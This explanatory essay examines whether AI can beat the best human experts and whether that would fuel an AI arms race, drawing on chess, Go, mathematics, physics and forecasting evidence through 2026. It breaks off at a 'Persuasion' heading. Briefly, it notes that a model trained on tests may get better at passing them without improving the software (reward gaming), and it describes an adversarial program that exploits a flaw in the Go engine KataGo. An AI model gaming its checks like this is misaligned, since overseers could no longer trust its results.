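# Whether AI Can Surpass the Best Humans, and Whether That Would Cause an Arms Race

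## The two claims and the steps that connect them

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often join two claims. The first is that AI will do valuable tasks better than the best human practitioners, such as the strongest programmers, chemists or military planners. The second is that this prospect drives companies and states to race one another, and that racing leads them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. American politicians who believe both claims tend to conclude that their country must hurry, while many safety researchers who believe them conclude that everyone should slow down.

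Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a recent version in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Such AI could help design its successors, which might quickly lead to far more capable systems. Some writers think that the first state to get there could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues argue that governments' fear of such a takeover could be enough to set off an arms race, even if the takeover isn't feasible.

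### The argument in five steps

In full, the argument has five steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. AI passes the best humans at valuable tasks. This fails if something holds machine performance near the human best, or if AI excels only at tasks that are easy to score and worth little. The evidence lies in the theory of machine performance, in what AI could and could not do in 2026, and in how fast it improves.
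2. Whoever holds such AI gains a large advantage. Sceptics reply that a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production, which may shrink the gain. The question is what better AI is worth in money and in military power.
3. The advantage goes to whoever is ahead, and it lasts. If rivals can copy or steal the technology within months, everyone gets the benefit and nobody keeps the lead. How long leads last therefore matters as much as how large they are.
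4. Rivals see this and speed up. They might instead doubt it, want something else from AI, or judge that racing would hurt them. Game theory can show when speed pays, but only the conduct of real companies and governments can show whether they respond that way.
5. Speeding up makes them accept more risk. This fails where safety work also makes a better product, or where a regulator, a customer or an agreement with the rival makes haste expensive. The test is what developers and states have done under pressure, and what could restrain them.

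A chain of five steps is less likely to hold than its individual steps suggest. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). But this calculation doesn't account for rivals acting on what they believe about a lead. A government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance may speed up and cut corners even if AI can't bring it.

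*Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races*, a post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, examines that case. It breaks the American argument for racing into four theses: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; that it would be good for the United States to have one; that the country can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying is still its best option even after rivals react. Advocates usually debate the last thesis and take the rest for granted. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for "complete world domination". If no AI that could give such a lead is within reach, Mateusz argues, the two powers could race anyway and end in something like the nuclear stand-off, with neither dominant and both in more danger.

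### Better than which humans?

"Better than humans" can mean better than a typical person, a typical professional, the best human practitioner, or all humans pooling their knowledge and checking one another's work. The human range is the span from beginner to best practitioner.

Chess shows that a program can pass one threshold without passing the next. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that chess programs already played better than "almost all humans". They could therefore beat the typical person, but professionals are so few that a program could lose to every one of them and still beat almost all humans. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed until 1997. Even a program that beats the champion might lose to fifty grandmasters who confer for a week over each move.

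The race argument rests on AI surpassing the best humans because, until then, a state without the AI can hire people to do work of the same standard. Once AI surpasses the best practitioner, no person can supply equivalent work at any price. But AI systems can copy themselves, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so even below this threshold a state would gain an advantage from having, for example, a hundred thousand cheap AI engineers of ordinary talent.

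Surveys of AI researchers use a different standard. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The definition is extremely broad, because machines fall short of HLMI if people remain better or cheaper at even one task. It is less strict about how good the machines must be, since "human workers" need not mean the best ones and the machines need only be slightly better than the workers they are compared with.

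Superintelligence requires a much wider margin over humans than HLMI does. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the late 1990s, Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. Unlike the definition of HLMI, this one ignores cost, so a superintelligence that cost more to run than the staff it replaced would not count as HLMI. Machines that did every job one percent better and one percent cheaper would be HLMI but nowhere near superintelligence. Researchers do not assume that superintelligence would immediately follow HLMI. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines vastly better than humans at all professions (vastly more capable, or vastly cheaper) would exist within two years of HLMI, the median answer was 10 percent.

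The race argument can start without HLMI or superintelligence. AI that beat the best humans at a few highly valuable tasks, such as finding software flaws or designing weapons, could alarm a rival even if the AI still failed at many ordinary jobs.

### Arms race, technology race, commercial competition

An arms race is an open-ended build-up in which rival states each respond to the other's military strength. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined it more strictly, as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. He applied the term only to states of roughly comparable strength whose defence policies depend heavily on each other. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in Wallace's arms races they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes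 by 20 or 25.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that AI fails it. The United States and China may well qualify as interdependent rivals, but military spending on AI was too low. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whichever organisation learns to use the technology. At that share, a military that doubled its AI spending in a year would raise its total budget by about 1 percent, so AI alone could hardly push a country past Wallace's threshold. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) repeats Scharre's objection and adds that what looks like a race may be parallel modernization,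 in which each side buys new equipment for its own reasons.

But Wallace's test fits AI awkwardly, because it counts military budgets, and most of the money for AI comes from private companies whose models have both civilian and military uses. Scharre replies that adding the private money would make the total larger and the word "arms" less apt. This is a fair point about terminology, but it does little to ease concerns about safety. Scharre himself warns that militaries may skimp on testing and field unsafe systems if they merely believe they are in a race. He prefers to describe the situation as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another and provoke a response that leaves both less safe.

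A technology race is a contest to reach a capability first. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum post about a mathematical model of rival AI teams by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, distinguished this from an arms race, in which each side wants to stay ahead in case of a fight. By that standard, the rush to build the first atomic bomb was a technology race, even though the goal was a weapon. Another commenter objected that the AI systems on the way to superintelligence are useful too, so a developer wants to be ahead the whole way and not only at the finish. Later events support this objection, since companies now sell each intermediate model and the revenue helps pay for the next.

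Ordinary commercial competition is different again. It has no finish line, and the runner-up can still do well. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes AI as a commercial competition in which profit drives innovation, the leading companies are not building weapons, and revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, commenting on Bostrom's work in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide, suggested that firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest if customers preferred careful companies. He was still willing to call market competition an arms race, and thought AI was already in one.

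The three can overlap in a single project. A company that trains a model to win customers may also help develop a capability that its government wants before a rival government gets it.

### Racing and having a reason to race

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, giving up some safety, because a rival might get ahead. A race incentive exists when going faster is the best choice for each party. Either can exist without the other. Two companies may have a race incentive but hold back because a law binds them both. A government may race without such an incentive because it has misjudged its rival. A company may also move fast simply to reach customers sooner, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from racing.

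Much of the dispute about China depends on this difference. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission had cited no evidence that China's government intended to build AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz himself thought in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and cared mostly about particular applications. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues similarly judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could cause China to start racing too.

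Some critics doubt both that rivals would race and that they would have an incentive to. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that racing may not benefit even the party in front, because the eventual winner might be the AI itself.

### Where the argument came from

The first claim is much older than the second. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His condition,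 which later writers often dropped, was that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good brought rivalry into his argument later, in a biographical note he wrote for a 1998 award ceremony. The documentary maker James Barrat reports the note in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction", and he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Vinge had already made the point more generally in 1993, when he wrote that the economic and military advantage of each advance in automation is so compelling that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

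Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence 28*, argued that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. A year later, a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Officials soon began using the phrase too. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". By 2020 the US Air Force's chief buyer, Will Roper, was warning of a "digital arms race with China".

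All of these speakers had military uses of AI in mind. The larger idea, a race to AI so capable that whoever had it first would determine the world's future, became prominent only in 2024. Mateusz mainly credits two essays for this: *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake.

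American politicians have since used the race in arguments about domestic law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, whose advice when he announced a hearing that year was to "outrace" China in innovation and not to "saddle" AI developers with European-style rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in an order to build AI into a range of military systems. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

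## Why machine performance need not stop at the human best

One objection to the first step of the argument, that AI passes the best humans at valuable tasks, is that AI learns from people. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets much of its ability from predicting the next word in text that humans wrote. Developers often then train it on worked examples by skilled people. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training such models, concludes that a model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly can only match them, so extra demonstrations "define the ceiling" and can't raise it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, likewise wrote that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks.

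*FetchMan* (2026) describes such a ceiling in a humanoid robot that learned, in simulation, to grasp and lift objects by copying a scripted controller. Its performance levelled off as the number of demonstrations rose from 5,000 to 150,000. The script tracked which phase of the movement it was in, but the robot couldn't access that information, so more copying couldn't teach it when to switch phases. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, then improved its performance.

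But a task can allow better performance than copying humans can reach. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. He is far weaker than the best computers, and a program that outplays him isn't especially hard to write. The paper argues that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

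Training rewards a language model for predicting text, not for copying as such. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A person can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), a supplement to a book on AI risk, makes the same point with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets without finding the law behind them. A model that had to predict his next entry for Mars would do better if it worked out how planets move.

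Commenters disputed Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that the training task is harder than being a human. But even one who called his reasoning invalid accepted that the task keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That reward doesn't guarantee that a model will improve. Yudkowsky did not expect a language model to factor large numbers, and the book supplement cites studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Whether a machine surpasses the people it learns from depends on the training method.

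### Averaging away individual errors

The simplest method starts with many people's answers to the same question. The model learns how often each answer occurs, then gives the most common one. If people make different mistakes, the model doesn't repeat them.

Suppose three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4 percent. With eleven such experts, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time, though no individual has improved.

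Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players below a certain rating, and did not give the models the rules or the ratings. The models assign a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how they choose. At temperature 1, a model picks each move about as often as the players did. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. If 40 percent of players find the good move in a position and the other 60 percent split evenly among six blunders, the model blunders about six times in ten at temperature 1 but almost always plays the good move near zero.

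Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best expert it learned from. At temperature 1, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. In the experiments, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 at very low temperature, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

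That failure bears on whether AI can surpass the best humans. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who also makes random blunders, but that the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player isn't just random blunders. Consistent with this, the moves in their data became less varied as the rating limit rose. If the pattern holds elsewhere, averaging helps a model least when the people it learns from are already good. A rating of 1500 is also an amateur's standard, and Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

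Averaging depends on experts making different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who each knew a random fifth of a set of invented facts and had the rest wrong. A model trained on a hundred of them answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the others gave many different wrong ones.

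Shared errors reduce the gain from voting. If the 70 percent experts all hold the same misconception on one question in five, each must be right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest. A majority of three is then right 76.6 percent of the time overall, and adding more experts cannot raise the group above 80 percent. If all their errors coincide, the group stays at 70 percent. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most experts get wrong. When each expert is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of eleven about 25 percent.

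### Combining what no one person knows

A model can avoid some shared misconceptions if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, observes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write so much of the material about water. For the same reason, it may answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Abreu and colleagues tested the idea by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 areas. Even when each simulated expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, a model trained on enough experts came close to a perfect score, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own areas.

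Such a model has a lower average error than any individual, but it may never beat the hydrologist on questions about water. Cunningham therefore distinguishes beating the best single human overall from beating the best human on each question, which he calls "super-strong" superhuman performance. The arms race argument depends on something close to super-strong performance, because a state with a water problem can hire a hydrologist.

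A machine can meet the higher standard by combining facts that different people know. In an example adapted from Cunningham, there are three unknown numbers, x, y and z. Anna knows that x + y + z = 10 and x − y + z = 4, so she can work out that y = 3. Ben knows that x + y + z = 10 and x + y − z = 6, so he can work out that z = 2. Neither can calculate x − y − z. A machine that has read both their notebooks can work out that x = 5 and therefore that x − y − z = 0.

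Real models do this less reliably. Abreu and colleagues asked a small language model questions that required two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know a person's birthplace and another might know who governs that place. The model got 34 percent right, against 20 percent for a simple statistical shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 percent. Writing out the step splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered. The experiment shows that a model can combine knowledge that no single source contained, but the facts were simple and the questions had a fixed form. Scientific discovery usually also requires noticing which facts belong together.

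### Search and self-play

Search starts with a way to propose options and a way to judge them. The machine tries out many options, follows the promising ones further, and returns something better than its first guess. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind that shows how much search adds. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program simulated 1,600 lines of play, favouring moves that looked good or that it had seldom tried.

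The finished program had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the network's first choice of move without searching ahead, slightly below an earlier version that had beaten the European champion. With search, its rating was 5,185, far above that of the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. When two players are 200 points apart, the stronger one wins about three games in four. The gap here is more than 2,000 points, so the program without search would almost never beat the program with search.

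Self-play uses search to produce the training data. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and no human games. It played against itself, choosing each move by search. Training then adjusted the network to reduce a quantity that is essentially

(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the game's actual result (+1 or −1), v is the result the network predicted, π is the set of move probabilities that search arrived at, and p is the network's own first guess at them. Reducing it brings the network's judgement closer to the real outcome and its instinct closer to what it would choose after long thought. A better network makes the next round of search better too, and the cycle repeats. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the player, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

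Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on moves by human experts. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for longer won 89 of 100 games against a program that used much the same method but also drew on human games and human-designed features. In Go, at least, learning from human examples helped at first but later limited how well the program played.

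### Learning from outcomes that can be checked

Most valuable work isn't a game against an equal opponent, but some of it can be checked automatically. Tests show whether a program runs correctly, and proof-checking software can verify every line of a mathematical argument. Reinforcement learning can use the checker's results as its reward. The developer supplies problems, the model attempts each one many times, and the checker marks the attempts. Training then makes the choices that led to success more likely, and the improved model moves on to harder problems.

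The model does not have to be good at a problem at first. If it succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and it can learn from that success. But if it never succeeds, it gets no training signal, which is one reason developers usually start with human examples.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad contestants are school pupils, but by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

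A model trained on human ratings can surpass human writers, because many of us can recognise a good summary or a persuasive speech that we couldn't have written. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred such a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, though he notes that the human writers may not have been aiming at the same goal. The model still can't easily surpass the raters' judgement, since a strategy they fail to appreciate earns no reward. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion beforehand.

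An automatic checker also misses some errors. Software can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail in a case they didn't think of. A model that trains on those tests will get better at passing them whether or not the software it writes improves.

### Speed, cost and copies

AI can also beat a human organisation while doing every part of the job worse than the organisation's best member. In a project with twenty steps that must all succeed, the best human expert might get each step right 99 percent of the time and so complete the project 82 percent of the time. An AI system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete it only 36 percent of the time. Goldfeder and colleagues count this kind of compounding error among the chief weaknesses of language models. But if the AI is cheap enough to attempt the whole project ten times, and the attempts fail independently,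 the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent.

Making many attempts helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded, so the advantage is greatest where checking is easy. The attempts must also fail for different reasons. Copies of one model share its training and often its mistakes, and a hundred copies with the same misconception are no better than one, as is true of human experts who all make the same mistake.

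A developer can copy a model as easily as any other file, and how many copies can run at once depends on the supply of chips. Organisations can also run teams of people in parallel, but the best people are few and take decades to train. Even a hundred thousand copies of a model, though, would help little with a decision that can't be divided up or tried twice, such as whether to go to war.

Speed can also improve quality. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that chess programs that search through possible continuations do roughly what human players do, but much faster and more accurately. Judged by the moves alone, the result is better chess. In other work, speed matters by itself. A mediocre repair to a computer network within a minute may be worth more than an excellent one the next day.

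### Where the limits lie

Some tasks have a maximum possible performance. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the program Cepheus solved limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, in 2015. A later program might win more money from weak opponents, but it can't beat Cepheus in the long run.

In other tasks, human judgement defines the right answer. A sentence means roughly what its readers take it to mean, so Cunningham concludes that a machine can beat people at understanding it only by being more consistent or by outdoing careless readers. This also affects some famous test results. On ImageNet, a test in which programs name the object in a photograph, a Microsoft program reached an error rate of 3.6 percent in 2015, against a reported 5.1 percent for humans. But people wrote the labels, and researchers later judged about 6 percent of them wrong, so a perfect score would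 have meant agreeing with every label, including the wrong ones. A fairer test of eyesight, as Cunningham suggests, would use blurred photographs whose content is already known.

Chance also limits how far a machine can surpass people. If the available evidence gives an event a 60 percent probability, the best possible forecaster will predict it and be right six times in ten. If the best humans are already right 58 percent of the time on such events, a perfect machine would improve on them by two percentage points. Extra intelligence helps only to the extent that people have missed something in the evidence.

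Feedback is a more serious obstacle, because it affects so much important work. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in simulators with precise rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They hope to address such problems with measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, which users could combine to suit their goals. This would widen the range of tasks a machine can learn, but the measurements are often slow and are only proxies for what people want. AlphaGo Zero finished about nineteen practice games a second in its first three days of training, while a school reform may take ten years to show results. Exam scores can also rise because teachers drilled their pupils for the exam.

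Much of science also needs physical experiments. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in Brahe's records, and even a more intelligent astronomer would have needed those records. A machine could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow, for instance. Simulation can remove some of the waiting. The *FetchMan* robot worked in the real world after training entirely in simulation, which was possible because engineers understand the mechanics of grasping well enough to simulate them. They don't understand how an untested drug affects the brain well enough to do the same.

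Finally, people sometimes want a human to do the work. They still watch grandmasters play, though chess programs on a phone are stronger, and many would refuse a machine as their priest or juror. This preference protects some jobs, but it does little to weaken the argument that AI would cause an arms race, since few of these jobs would give one state an advantage over another.

### Which tasks the argument covers

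The case that machines can surpass the best humans is strongest for tasks where people are far from the limit of what is possible and a machine can check its own attempts quickly and with few resources. Formal mathematics meets both conditions. So do finding flaws in software, where an attack on a test system either works or fails, and much of the work of making programs run faster. A machine can excel at these tasks without being good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialized systems on the grounds that a system with limited resources will predict protein structures better if it doesn't also have to do laundry.

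Drug discovery and weapons design are in between. Software can screen millions of candidate molecules or simulate an airframe, but progress after that depends on how fast laboratories and test ranges can run physical tests.

The argument is weakest for diplomacy, long-range political judgement and military strategy. Wars are rare, no two are alike, and nobody can rerun one to see whether a different plan would have worked. War games give fast feedback, but a system trained on them gets better at the game, which may differ from a real war in ways the game's designers haven't noticed.

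## Where AI beats the best humans in 2026 and where it does not

By late 2026, AI had surpassed the best humans at proving mathematical theorems and at changing strangers' minds in text conversations. It was about level with professional forecasters, and robots still did housework far worse than an ordinary adult. For many valuable jobs, nobody had compared AI with the best practitioners.

### What makes a comparison fair

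Whether AI beats humans depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) reviews an experiment on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI system diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. But the physicians were generalists who couldn't use search engines or ask colleagues, and the cases were extreme ones that a hospital would normally send to specialists. The AI therefore beat generalists working alone, which is a much lower standard than beating the best diagnosticians.

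In OpenAI's GDPval test, experienced professionals compare AI and human work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. A model that wins half of these comparisons is about as good as the typical professional in the sample, but it may be far worse than the best. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about ten games in eleven. If the best practitioner of a job has the same lead over the typical one, a model that only matches the typical one will lose to the best about ten times in eleven. A model as good as the best would win about 91 percent of its comparisons with typical professionals, or somewhat fewer if the graders can't always recognise better work.

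Whether AI outperforms human experts can depend on how much time they have. Margondai and colleagues cite a test of AI research tasks on which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The humans' pay also matters, because people try harder for a large prize. The AI's cost matters too, because a company or state gains little from AI work that costs more than an expert's.

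Models may also have seen the answers. In SWE-bench, a popular programming test, models have to fix bugs in public software projects. Given only a description of the bug, they could name the file that contained it far more often for projects in the test than for other projects, which suggests that they had memorised some of the material. Testing models on unpublished problems and open questions reduces this risk.

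Finally, a system that is excellent on average can have a weakness an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, though human amateurs could easily beat the program. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then slowly encircled KataGo's surrounding stones, and KataGo did not detect the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used the same method without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. An AI that wins every ordinary match may therefore still lose to an enemy who has had time to study it, which matters most for military uses.

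### Mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a demanding test of whether AI beats the best humans, because every mathematician who has tried them has failed, despite having no time limit and the prospect of fame. The answers can't leak beforehand, since nobody has found them yet. Grading can also be objective, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean.

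The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

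*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

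Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that, by Alpöge's account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is unclear how close mathematicians were to a proof without AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page manuscript without AI, though Masullo says it is far from ready.

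The Riemann proof therefore shows what a leading mathematician can do with AI. That may be enough for the race argument, since a state would also have its experts work with AI. But other results needed much less expertise from the person prompting the AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted some of the AI agents that solved important problems.

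The broadest evidence is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which covered 372 open problems. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power behind the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. It also reports that the release fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent, and OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days.

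OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total comes to about $1,000 to $11,000 per success, far less than a year of a mathematician's time. Humans hadn't solved the other 91 percent either, so the model's failures on those problems don't show that humans are better.

One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She said the proof contained a completely new construction, which she called "some alien craziness", and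 that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. A model can evidently surpass the best mathematicians at finding a proof while explaining it worse than most of them would.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities that a computer can calculate from a square grid of numbers with n rows. Both quantities add up products of n entries, one from each row and column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, while the permanent adds them all. Those signs make the determinant much easier: the number of steps it requires grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof, as Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), shows that the permanent requires at least about

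exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n whatever k is. No fixed power of n is therefore enough. OpenAI released its proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and both companies supplied Lean versions.

The best-informed people can also be wrong about what is true. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps. The ordinary method gives ω = 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method with ω of about 2.81. Many experts later became extremely confident that the true value was 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has now proved that it is exactly 9/4.

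### Theoretical physics

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest unpublished calculations they could devise with a checkable answer. They collected 50 and did not remove those that AI could solve. With access to the web and software tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for an average of under $3 each. Without the web, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 92 percent, which suggests that both had learned much of the literature.

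No physicist took the test, so the human standard is an estimate. According to Chandra and colleagues, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One of them took about a day to solve a black-hole problem by adapting his own earlier calculation, and they estimate that other experts would have needed several days. The marking also involved some judgement, because two questions turned out not to fully specify their conventions, and the marking key allows for the different choices the AI agents made.

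Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best researchers at concrete calculations. The claim is plausible for accuracy and very strong for speed and breadth, since they doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems in the test. But these problems extend known methods, and a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. AI agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics when the test appeared in October 2026.

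### Forecasting

AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won it before.

A team of the ten best bots statistically tied a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025.

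The two results are compatible. The Cup ranked individual entrants, and when many people compete, luck helps decide who finishes first. Pooling ten forecasts cancels some individual errors, so the professional team was probably harder to beat than any of its members. Together, the results put AI level with the best humans, or slightly ahead of most of them as individuals. Even a much better forecaster might have won only narrowly, because chance limits how well anyone can predict these events.

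### Persuasion

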